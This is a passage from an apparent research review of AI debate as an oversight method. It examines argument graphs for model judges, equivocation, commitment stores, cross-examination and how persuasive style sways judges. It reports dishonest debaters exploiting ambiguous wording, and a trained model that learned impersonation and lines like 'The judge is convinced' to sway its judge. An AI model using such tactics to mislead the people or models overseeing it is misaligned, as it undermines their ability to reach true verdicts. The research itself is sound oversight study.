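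Most of the labels also record who won. One of the worked cases by Han and colleagues concerns a live debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sport. The side in favour won, because its support in the audience rose by 19 points while the other side's fell by 4. Perplexity Decider gave this outcome a probability of 0.385. Two rebuttals to the opposing side in the graph argued that emotional anecdotes would not win over undecided voters. The formula gave 0.492 with the links from these rebuttals switched off and 0.526 with them on, so including them led it to predict the right winner. The graph helped to forecast the audience's reaction, not to decide whether sport should permit the drugs. A judge in AI debate has to resist an argument that would win over an audience if the answer behind it is false.

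### How the way a graph is written affects the reader

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 49 kinds of question about graphs, such as how many links they contain. The graphs were written as plain lists of links, JSON (a common data format) and two styles of Python code. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, was right about 88% of the time in every format but one. Qwen 7B did best with JSON, at 34%. Models that had received extra training on graph problems were the least stable, with accuracy on a given task typically varying by about 10 percentage points between formats, compared with 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B. A judge trained on claim graphs in one format is therefore likely to be less reliable if the format later changes.

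The order of the links mattered too. Shuffling a plain list of links hurt accuracy more than shuffling an adjacency list, probably because an adjacency list keeps each node's links together. In a debate, an adjacency list puts every reply to a claim in one place, while a shuffled list of links might put the only strong objection forty lines from the other replies.

Newer models seem less sensitive to how facts are presented. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions. Each question came with about 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database whose entries have the form "subject, relation, object". Canedo wrote the facts in seven formats, from ordinary sentences to specialised database notation, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Scores for the best and worst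 formats differed by 0.234 when one fact was enough to answer the question, but by only 0.036 when the answer needed three linked facts. Changing the order of the facts made no measurable difference, even with 200 of them.

The gap on single-fact questions seemed to depend on whether a format spelled out the relation in readable words, so a claim graph should probably use the word "attacks" instead of a code. The comparison between single-fact and linked questions is less reliable, because Canedo took them from different question sets and accuracy on the linked questions was low in every format.

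The models' scores depended much more on which facts they received than on how Canedo wrote them. Replacing about half of the 50 facts with irrelevant ones changed the score by 0.003, as long as the facts needed for the answer stayed in. Replacing the correct set with an unrelated one lowered the score from 0.627 to 0.231. This suggests that when an extractor builds a claim graph, omitting the decisive reply does more damage than leaving in irrelevant claims. The comparison is limited because Canedo's irrelevant facts were true statements about other subjects, whereas a debater may add surplus claims to mislead the judge.

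Models that have to reason through graphs in text also do worse as the graphs get larger. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 72B on difficult graph problems, many of which combined several tasks. It answered 31.7% correctly on graphs with 10 nodes and 0.5% on graphs with 10,000. Few debates will have more than a hundred claims, so the low score on the smallest graphs is more worrying than the drop on the largest.

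The layout of a transcript can also affect a model judge. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-marking system in which one model argues for the essay's merits, another criticises it, and a third reads both and gives the marks. The marks were most reliable when the judge read one case for the essay followed by one rebuttal. They were less reliable when two separate threads were put together or the critic went first, and reliability dropped sharply with a second round of debate. *Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping only the best-supported reason for each answer as a debate grows. Both results suggest that a model judge may benefit from a shorter record whether or not it shows links, so a fair test of graphs has to separate the effect of showing links from the effect of shortening the record.

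### The missing experiment

What is still missing is a test in which model judges see the same adversarial debates in both formats, on questions with known answers. It wouldn't be very difficult to run. Each judge would see every debate in five versions, in separate sessions:

1. The question alone, to show what the judge believes without a debate.
2. The full transcript.
3. The claims from the transcript, word for word, as a numbered list without links.
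4. The same list with the support and attack links, as an adjacency list.
5. The same list with the links attached to the wrong claims at random.

If judges do better with the linked list than with the plain list, the links help. If they do equally well with both lists, and better than with the transcript, the benefit comes from condensing the debate. A judge that does equally well with random links isn't using the links, and may just be responding to a tidy layout.

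The judge shouldn't be able to answer the questions reliably alone, and one debater should have to defend a wrong answer. Each pair should also swap sides, so that a stronger debater isn't always defending the right answer. The stored transcripts from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* would do for a pilot. The judges in those debates marked each debater's answer as correct or incorrect, with a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and could mark both incorrect. But the critic didn't have to disagree, and the debates are short, so the main experiment would need longer ones as well.

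Making the graphs takes the most care. In an early study for the Graphionale experiment, Wang and colleagues prompted a model to rewrite each claim concisely, add unstated premises if the logic needed them, and draw only support links. That prompt suits an explanation of a single answer, but in a debate it would give the graph judge information that the transcript judge lacked and leave out every objection. Copying the claims word for word avoids the first problem. People should check the links in the main test, and a second run with a program's unchecked links would show how much extraction errors hurt the results.

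Judges given graphs and judges given transcripts should get the same instructions, answer format and extra information. Canedo had to retract a finding that graphs made models worse on questions with long chains of facts, because the models with the graph, unlike those without it, had been told to use only the facts provided. Scores and first estimates, like those Han and colleagues' graph judge received, should go to both groups or neither.

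The researchers should also keep every raw reply from the judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion between two judges raised measured accuracy by as much as 0.317 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software hadn't stored the raw replies, and it recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, so no one can tell how much of the improvement was real. Judges who read an unfamiliar graph format might produce more unreadable verdicts than judges who read prose, and a default answer would make that look like a difference in judgment.

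Because the judges see the same debates in every version, the useful numbers are how many wrong verdicts become right with the graph and how many right ones become wrong. If the two formats lead to different verdicts on 10% of questions, detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 870 questions, and a 2-point difference would take almost 2,000. Model judges can easily judge that many questions, and most of the gaps in Han and colleagues' table are about 2 to 3 points.

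The researchers should also record which side each error favours. A judge who is right more often with a graph might still be more likely to believe a false answer when the dishonest debater is skilled. To check this, they would have to report accuracy separately for debates that the transcript judge found easy and those the wrong side almost won.

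## Shifts of meaning and the record of what each debater has said

A graph fixes the wording of each claim, but a debater can still change what the claim means mid-argument. This weakens the second premise in the case for a graph, which is that fixed claims prevent such shifts.

Equivocation means establishing a claim with a word in one sense and then drawing a conclusion from it in another. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, put arguments of this kind at the head of the fallacies of confusion. He observed that they do contain evidence, "but to a different point". Suppose debater A argues as follows in the pump debate:

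- The log shows the seal past its service life, so the seal was worn.
- A worn seal leaks, so the pump failed because its seal was worn.

Suppose a graph shows "The seal was past its service life" supporting "The seal was worn", which supports "The pump failed because its seal was worn". In the first link, "worn" means past its service life, and in the second it means physically damaged. The chain looks valid because the same word appears in both claims. To find the fault, a judge has to choose one sense and test both links with it.

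| Meaning of "worn" | From the log to "the seal was worn" | From "the seal was worn" to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Past its service life | Holds | Fails, because an old seal can still be tight |
| Physically damaged | Fails, because the log records only age | Holds, if the damage was bad enough |

A formula that scores each link separately will not detect a shift in meaning between links. Suppose a judge gives the log a score of 0.9 as evidence that the seal was old, and gives the other two claims starting scores of 0.5. DF-QuAD then gives "the seal was worn" a score of 0.95 and the conclusion 0.975. If the judge instead reads "worn" as "damaged" throughout and lowers the log's score to 0.3, the conclusion's score falls to 0.825.

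Meaning can also drift over several turns. Debater A might say that the seal's face had worn away, then that the seal showed wear, then that it was at the end of its life, and then that it was due for replacement. Each statement is close to the one before it, but B's inspection contradicts the first and has no bearing on the last. If a graph gives each version its own node, the judge can compare the four wordings and see the drift. If an extractor merges them as repetitions of one claim, the graph won't show the drift.

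### Ambiguity in OpenAI's 2019 experiments

The 250-character claims in Barnes and colleagues' physics debates were often ambiguous, partly because a small claim taken out of an argument loses the context that shows what its words mean.

One of their examples concerns an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" can refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. It can also mean the volume below the waterline or the water displaced by the ice's weight. The dishonest debater argued that the displacement would increase when the air escaped, so water would spill over the edge. If the honest debater disputed the increase, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the remaining ice, which does displace more water. If the honest debater disputed the spill, the dishonest debater used it to mean the ice and the air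 together.

The honest debater could explain the switch to the judge, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit. The judge couldn't rule against every ambiguous debater either, because honest debaters also had to use short, ambiguous phrases. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

Cross-examination, their remedy, puts the question to an earlier copy of the opponent, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. For the iceberg, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. There are three possible outcomes:

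1. The copy says only the ice. The honest debater then attacks the step to the spill, because water spills only if the total displacement rises.
2. The copy says the ice and the air. The honest debater then attacks the claim that displacement rises, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower.
3. The copy won't give a clear answer. The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasion.

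The theoretical argument has the same form. Two debaters disagree about the result of a very long computation, whose intermediate states are too large to write out, so they can only summarise them. After a few rounds of halving the computation, a huge number of full states may fit both the summary and one half, and a huge number may fit both the summary and the other half, without any state fitting both halves. The liar can then use the ambiguous summary to defend whichever half is attacked, as debater A does with "worn". An early copy of the debater that answers questions about single digits of a state has to either describe one state consistently, which shows where the error is, or contradict itself.

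This argument assumes that the two debaters, as copies of the same model, each know everything the other knows. But models assigned to opposite sides may spend their effort on different parts of the problem. Honest copies could also disagree about an obscure question, and an opponent could present the disagreement as a lie. Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle, because they thought the game had no equilibrium. A debater benefits from answers its opponent can't predict, but its own copies still have to agree with each other.

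They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but didn't measure its effect. They also suggested that whenever an answer surprised the other side, human debaters go back to the round in question and resume from there. The debater who gave the answer would have to stick to it. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could claim to be surprised every time.

### What a commitment store records

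In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin used commitment stores, which are running lists of what each side has asserted and not withdrawn. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993), which draws on that joint work, describes two parties who take on and retract commitments as they reason together.

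In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) reviewed systems of this kind and identified six common moves. In the table, p is any statement and S is a set of reasons.

| Move | What the speaker does | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Asserts p | Adds p |
| Why p | Asks for reasons to believe p | None |
| p since S | Gives S as reasons for p | Adds S and, in some systems, p |
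| Concede p | Admits p | Adds p |
| Retract p | Withdraws p | Removes p |
| Question p | Asks for the other side's opinion on p | None |

The store holds public positions, which may differ from beliefs. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who pleads innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. This suits AI debate, because a judge can use the store without knowing what a model believes. It also means that the store will contain no contradictions from a debater who lies consistently.

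A longer version of the pump debate uses all six moves.

| Turn | What the debater says | Move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: The pump failed because its seal was worn. | Claim | A's store gains this claim |
| 2 | B: Why? | Why | None |
| 3 | A: The log shows the seal past its service life, and a seal that old is worn. | Since | A's store gains both reasons |
| 4 | B: It was past its service life. | Concede | B's store gains this statement |
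| 5 | B: But the inspection found it intact. | Claim | B's store gains this claim |
| 6 | B: Was the seal damaged? | Question | None |
| 7 | A: No, it was not damaged. | Claim | A's store gains "the seal was not damaged" |
| 8 | B: Then why would it make the pump fail? | Why | None |
| 9 | A: Worn seals leak, and a leaking seal is a damaged one. | Since | A's store gains both reasons |
| 10 | A: I withdraw the claim that a seal that old is worn. | Retract | A's store loses that statement |

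The contradiction appears after turn 9. A's store now contains the claims that the seal was past its service life, that a seal that old is worn, that worn seals leak and that a leaking seal is damaged. It also contains the claim that the seal was not damaged. No two entries are direct opposites, so a reader has to follow the chain to see the conflict. A could reply that "worn" meant something different in turn 3 than in turn 9, but that would admit the equivocation and break the link between the log and the failure. Turn 10 cuts the link from the log, which leaves A with no evidence that the seal was worn. The store still contains a contradiction, though, because the opening claim also implies that the seal was worn. To remove it, A would have to withdraw the opening claim or a statement from turn 7 or turn 9. A hasn't formally lost, because the opening claim is still in the store. Under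 the rules Prakken describes, a debater who retracts that claim can't win.

A more careful liar would avoid turn 9 and say that seals past their service life are a common cause of pump failure. This adds a plausible statement to the store without a contradiction, so B has to keep asking questions. Questions can also be unfair, and Walton discusses the example "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?", which traps anyone who answers yes or no. This trap is harder to set in the six-move system because each question is about one statement and the other side can reply that it has no commitment either way.

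### Who decides whether two sentences mean the same

In a formal system, statements are symbols, and each symbol has one fixed meaning. Writing both uses of "worn" as p therefore makes the equivocation part of the record, and writing them as p and q removes it. Someone has to make that choice before the record can be used.

According to Macagno, Hamblin treated equivocation as a procedural matter, a point of order that one party raises during the discussion, and didn't expect a theory to settle such cases from outside. Macagno also connects the interpretation of words with a presumption that they have their ordinary meaning. In a debate, this presumption would put the burden on A to say so if A meant only "old" by "worn".

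Recent systems use a language model to make the comparison. In the debating platform PERSUASIO, from *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, a model checks whether each new claim is already in the debater's store or "semantically similar" to something there, and if so, the program discards it. Suppose A's store contains "the seal was worn" and A now says that the seal was at the end of its life. If the model classifies these as similar, the store keeps only the first wording and doesn't record the shift. If the model classifies them as different, the store keeps both, but the update steps check only for repetition, concession and retraction, so they won't flag a conflict between the two.

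Concessions can go wrong in the same way. If B agrees that the seal was worn, meaning only that it was old, B's store will contain a sentence that A can use in the other sense.

The platform also relies on a model to label the moves. In a test on 60 sentences, three models from 2024 and 2025 had F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with "question", which does little harm because neither move changes the store. GPT-4o scored about 0.75 on the four moves that do change it. Newer models would probably do better, but a single claim mislabelled as a retraction could remove the statement that B needs to expose a contradiction.

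*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) uses a language model to look for conflicts instead of repetitions. A person builds up a set of commitments and denials on a subject while the model challenges them. When the model detects an apparent conflict among these, it proposes a "tension". The person can retract something, refine a statement or contest the tension, and only accepted tensions become part of the final record of what follows from what.

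Allen tested Elenchus on a 350-word section of PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from, with an expert who had helped edit the standards. The model extracted 10 commitments from the text and raised seven challenges, many of them about what a term covers, such as whether an "entity" with fixed aspects can change. The expert retracted one commitment and finished with 19. Six of the challenges matched issues that the standard's designers had documented, which shows that a model can find underspecified terms in a text. But Allen designed the case study to see whether Elenchus could organise what an expert already knew, not whether it could find problems the expert had missed, and did not compare it with another method.

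Elenchus lets the person reject false alarms, but Allen acknowledges that it has no equivalent protection against tensions the model misses. In an AI debate, the opponent has a reason to look for these, which might partly fill the gap. A bigger problem is that Elenchus lets the author of a position decide whether its parts conflict. Debater A would reject the tension between "worn" and "not damaged" by saying the words mean different things, so a debate version would need the judge to decide. It should also add A's reply to the store, so that A could no longer treat evidence of age as evidence of damage.

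Elenchus can also help with equivocation because its record doesn't chain inferences automatically. The expert accepted that one statement about PROV-O led to a second, and the second to a third, but the record didn't then include an inference from the first to the third. Allen uses this to keep the basic terms of the standard separate from its extensions. Under the same rule, A in the pump debate couldn't get from "past its service life" to "leaks" by way of "worn". A would have to defend "a seal past its service life leaks" as a separate claim, which doesn't contain the ambiguous word. The judge could then catch the fallacy without noticing that "worn" had two meanings. Honest debaters would have more work, though, since a chain of five claims has four links but six longer steps that might also need a defence.

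### Drift in long debates between models

The best evidence on drift in long model debates concerns worsening answers, not changes of meaning. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B discuss each problem for seven turns and vote on an answer after every turn. The copies had different expert personas but no assigned sides. The study defined "problem drift" as an answer scoring worse than an earlier one.

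| Type of task | Debates that drifted at some point |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge questions | 6.6% to 15.5% |
| Following instructions | 20.8% |
| Summarising, paraphrasing and translating | 74.6% to 88.6% |

The figures in the last row are high partly because the scoring compared each text with a reference, so a small change of wording could count as drift. On the question sets, drift was rarer but more serious, because it turned a right answer into a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions, 8.7% of debates ended with a worse answer than they had after the first turn, and 4.0% with a better one. Between 8.5% and 45.4% of drifting debates recovered, depending on the task.

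Eight people examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common fault was a lack of progress, such as repetition or going in circles (60 cases), followed by poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity (43). The last category covered overanalysis, overgeneralisation and trivial changes rather than ambiguity. No category counted words that changed meaning, so the study can't show how often this happens.

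The debates give some reason to expect that a record of earlier commitments would help. Each model could see only the previous turn and the latest agreed answer, so such a record would have supplied some of the missing context. It could also have flagged repetition. But models with access to the whole debate would benefit less, and the models in this study had no reason to mislead anyone.

Becker and colleagues also asked a model to detect drift by comparing consecutive answers on MMLU-Pro. It caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. The model was looking for worse answers rather than changes in meaning, but a judge who got that many false alarms about "worn" would soon learn to ignore them.

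### Definitions, questions and links to the original

A debate could include definitions as nodes. If A had to write "'Worn' means that the sealing face has lost material", then "a seal that old is worn" would become a factual claim that the log can't prove. B could also attack the definition. But the debaters need to know in advance which word will cause trouble, and the definition may need clarifying too, since "lost material" doesn't specify how much. In the Elenchus case study, clarifying a 350-word text nearly doubled the number of commitments, and a graph that grows this quickly soon becomes hard to read.

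Definitions also don't fit a graph that has only support and attack links. A definition of "worn" gives no reason to believe that the seal was worn, but if the graph attaches it as support, DF-QuAD will raise that claim's score. Definitions therefore need a separate kind of link that the formula ignores.

Debaters could also have a move for asking what a word means. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, designed one for discussions between medical experts. A participant who doesn't understand a term asks for clarification, and the answer goes into the other participant's commitment store. If everyone had agreed on the statement in question, that statement comes off the list of shared agreements until they agree on it again. If both sides in the pump debate had agreed that the seal was worn, asking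 what "worn" meant would end that shared agreement, but the statement would stay in each debater's own store.

Shaheen and colleagues assume that participants cooperate and can always clarify what they said, and they treat anything nobody challenges as agreed. In a debate, a dishonest participant would answer however was convenient, and an honest one who missed an ambiguity would be bound by it. Cross-examination deals with convenient answers by putting the question to an earlier copy of the debater. In the pump example, B should question the copy of A from turn 3, before the inspection came up. If the copy answers that "worn" means damaged, the log isn't enough to prove it. If it answers that "worn" means old, the inspection doesn't matter, but A has to explain how age alone stopped the pump. Either answer helps B, and the method works equally well on a prose transcript.

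Each node could also link to the passage it came from. This is the best protection against misreadings by the extractor, and the surrounding text often shows which sense of a word the debater intended. Elenchus keeps this kind of history, so a reader can trace each accepted inference back to the challenge that prompted it. Links help less when the original is also ambiguous. For example, the link from "The seal was worn" leads to A's "a seal that old is worn", which doesn't define "worn" either.

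To reveal gradual drift in meaning, the links should lead to every passage in which the debater made the claim. PERSUASIO discards statements that its model classifies as repeats. If it kept them in a dated list under the original claim, a judge could see "worn away", "showing wear", "at the end of its life" and "due for replacement" one after another. The model would still group the statements, but the judge could see when it had grouped ones that mean different things.

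## Persuasive style with and without imposed structure

Fixing the wording of each claim might also remove some of its persuasive style. The third premise in the case for a graph is that short claims remove this style, so the judge responds to the reasons and not the delivery.

Style here means whatever a debater can change while keeping the same evidence and reasoning. It includes an argument's length, confident tone, jargon, vividness and order of points. In the pump debate, "The log shows the seal past its service life" and "The log tells a damning story of a seal left to rot" are based on the same log entry. A graph limited to short, plain claims would presumably contain only the first version.

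But changes of style usually change the content a little. "Left to rot" implies neglect and damage, neither of which is in the log. A confident tone is useful information if the debater is usually right when confident, and a word like "probably" shows how strong a claim the debater is making. Jargon can be more exact than everyday words, and a vivid example may also be evidence. An extractor that shortens "the seal was probably worn" to "the seal was worn" removes a hedge, which makes the claim stronger.

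Researchers who want to change only the style therefore have to check that the argument stays the same. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models added loaded words, vivid language, imagery or storytelling to fallacious arguments, and annotators checked that the step from evidence to claim had not changed. People found the fallacies harder to detect in the emotional versions. Emotion has a less consistent effect on whether people find an argument convincing. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), which used English and German arguments, emotional intensity did not change more than half of people's judgments. When it did, it helped the argument more often than it hurt it.

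### Four manipulated styles

Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories is the best evidence that style sways the judges of AI debates. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose speeches the researchers had rewritten. Each debate was about one of four stories, with one model accusing the real culprit and another accusing an innocent suspect. Each side set the scene, made its case, then replied to the other. Each story had one plain debate, and another 64 rewritten debates covered every combination of story, style and side, with two versions of each. Each participant read a single debate, named the culprit and earned a bonus for being right.

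| Style | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Put key information early, so that it would colour what followed | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a hasty generalisation | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more, with one extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

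None of the four effects is significant by itself, and the data provide no evidence that they differ in size. The experiment therefore can't show which style is most important for a graph to remove. Two of the rewrites also changed more than style, because a fallacy is a fault in the reasoning and the longer speeches contained an extra reason.

The rewritten side also had an easy opponent. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so its rebuttal answered the original argument. A live opponent could have pointed out the fallacies and translated the jargon. But the researchers told the models which tricks to use, and models trained over many debates to win might find better ones.

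After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified the rewritten side, and they chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the bias may have protected them from it. But because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could reflect speaking order or how hard the stories were, because the same side always spoke first in a given story and there were only two stories of each kind.

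Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. A format that marks which claims rest on physical evidence might steer judges towards it, though in a detective story the physical evidence may be what the author used to settle the case.

### Model judges and skilled advocates

Model judges also respond to the advocate's skill. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Then 20 judge set-ups, built from models released in 2025, read one argument for each side and decided who should win. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so a judge that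 ignored their skill would have favoured each about half the time.

The stronger advocates won more often in all 20 set-ups, winning 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won 63% to 90% of its cases against the weakest.

This doesn't prove that style was responsible, because a better advocate may also find better points. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. A model with the summary beat the same model without it in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so content had some effect. But giving every advocate the summary didn't significantly narrow the gap between strong and weak ones for any judge. Much of a strong advocate's lead seems to have come from how it used the points rather than from knowing them.

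Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the model judges may have been reacting to features that lawyers don't care about. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

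The judges also responded differently to the number of arguments. The four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A format that encourages many short claims could therefore help a debater with one judge and hurt it with another.

GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, seemed the hardest judge for skilled advocates to sway, because it could hardly tell good arguments from bad ones. In a follow-up that paired the strongest and weakest advocates, it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides. When it read only an argument against its first verdict, it reversed that verdict 82% of the time. If a graph makes judges less sensitive to style, researchers will have to check that it hasn't done so just by confusing them.

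### Winning on points and winning over readers

If style and sound argument differ, a formal rule should rank debaters differently than readers do. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* tests this with 192 debates on PERSUASIO, the platform that keeps a commitment store for each debater. The debates concerned government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine language-model debaters (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups). In the plain set-up, one model wrote the replies. In the multi-agent set-up, several specialised agents drafted sentences and another picked the most persuasive. The third added example arguments from a database.

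The researchers ranked the debaters in two ways. For the formal ranking, a debater won if the opponent accepted the debater's opening claim or withdrew its own. A debate with no winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part, was a draw. For the persuasiveness ranking, 3,234 people compared four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, producing 9,702 judgments.

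The nine model versions took the top nine places for persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student who was only 15th for persuasiveness came first, and the student whom readers found least persuasive came 10th. Students held five of the top ten places in the formal ranking according to the published table, or six according to the accompanying text. They also took the bottom eight places, so the average model version still ranked higher than the average student (8th against 14th).

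The paper gives three measures of how far apart the rankings are:

- The Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders, is 0.381. Unrelated rankings would average 0.5, and two random rankings of 22 debaters would agree at least this well about one time in 16.
- Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each debater moves and divides by the largest possible total. It is 0.504, which means that the average debater moved five and a half places. Unrelated rankings would average about 0.67.
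- Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for chance, is 0.410.

The rankings are only loosely related. The clearest pattern is that models with access to the database did better with readers than their plain versions did, but worse under the formal rule.

| Model | Persuasiveness rank, plain | Persuasiveness rank, with database | Formal rank, plain | Formal rank, with database |
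|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that fluent and confident writing doesn't reliably make an argument logically sound. This conclusion assumes that a formal win is a sign of better logic. But the formal ranking may simply measure how willing each debater is to concede, because a debate ends only when someone gives in. A debater who never concedes can't lose, however bad its arguments are, and gets at least half a win from every debate. A fair-minded debater who admits that the opponent's opening claim is right loses immediately.

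PERSUASIO also had each model decide whether it had conceded. PERSUASIO acknowledges that some models may be more deferential than others and that a neutral adjudicator might have produced different results. The prompts are another complication, because they told the agent that chose the multi-agent models' sentences that concessions and retractions were the least persuasive moves. Students had no such instruction, but they could get a draw by not conceding for half an hour.

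The formal ranking also rests on far less data, about six debates per student. Mistral Medium's plain version came second without ever debating a person. Because the topic has no right answer, neither ranking shows whether the higher-ranked debaters were closer to the truth. The result fits with GRASP's failure to predict readers' votes, since in both cases formal scores didn't match persuasiveness, but it doesn't show that the formal score is more trustworthy.

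A better test would keep the 192 transcripts and have an independent judge check each argument for faults such as contradictions and unanswered objections. If debaters who rarely conceded did well in the formal ranking but had as many faults as the others, the ranking would be measuring stubbornness.

### When persuasive debaters help the truth

The main argument against blunting style is that persuasiveness can favour the honest side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. The figures were 54% and 78% with consultancy, and 48% and 60% with neither.

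To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. They then ran a tournament of 20 debaters of varying skill. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so judges were more accurate when both debaters were better. Consultants, who argue without an opponent, misled the judge more often when they were more persuasive.

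Two features of the format probably mattered. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words a turn because their model judges favoured longer texts. A program also checked the quotations, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. The researchers say that without this check a lying debater could simply invent a different story. The format therefore kept debaters from gaining an advantage through length and showed judges which quotations were genuine, while leaving debaters free to write prose. "Persuasiveness" here also included a good deal of content. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

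These results are from models that are now more than two years old, and later work has supported some of them:

- *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a benefit from selecting debate strategies for persuasiveness, again on stories hidden from the judge.
- On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate made human judges more accurate than consultancy did. When a consultant argued against the judges' initial beliefs, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.
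- In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, an unopposed model learned to use impersonation and lines such as "The judge is convinced". A deliberately weakened judge was easily swayed by the critic too, but letting the first model reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

The larger experiments with model judges showed that debate has a smaller and less reliable advantage when nobody hides a text from the judge. Carro and colleagues (2026) gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic before they read a debate, and their accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. When seven copies discussed a verdict, a judge in the minority who had the right answer gave it up in 16.5% of cases, while one with the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 8.6%. Persuasion among judges favoured the truth only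 when the judges were different enough from one another. In panels made up of different models, the corresponding figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

The more persuasive debater also doesn't always make the clearer arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recorded four models' views on 145 moral and political questions, then had the models debate them. The models won more debates when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that went against the model's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. If this also holds for questions of fact, a format that rewards clear, relevant claims could favour the debater who doesn't believe what it is arguing.

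### The graph as a persuasive style

Boxes, arrows and numbered premises make a graph look like a proof, and a judge may give an argument credit for that resemblance. All four of Liu and colleagues' manipulations have an equivalent in a graph. A debater who can't write long speeches can add more boxes, and a short node such as "The log records end-of-life elastomer degradation" can still be full of jargon. A debater can also draw a hasty generalisation as a support link that looks like any other. The claim at the top of the drawing, or on the first line of a serialized graph, can anchor the judge's view of whatever comes next.

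The experiments offer only indirect evidence that a structured style misleads judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that discussion made a group of model judges less reliable, and suggests that agents with "more structured expression" or a more dominant tone persuade others with plausible but fallacious arguments. The researchers support this possible explanation with a few cases, but they didn't vary structure separately from tone.

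*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that removing rhetoric is enough. It tested 14 model judges on questions about images, with explanations that used 41 persuasion techniques. Explanations that sounded more persuasive were not more misleading, and the judges differed widely in which techniques worked on them. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer 98.5% and 100% of the questions on their own, but persuasive explanations still made them 7.2 and 6.2 points worse at rejecting wrong answers. If plausible explanations mislead judges whether or not they are eloquent, a graph of short, plausible claims may mislead them too.

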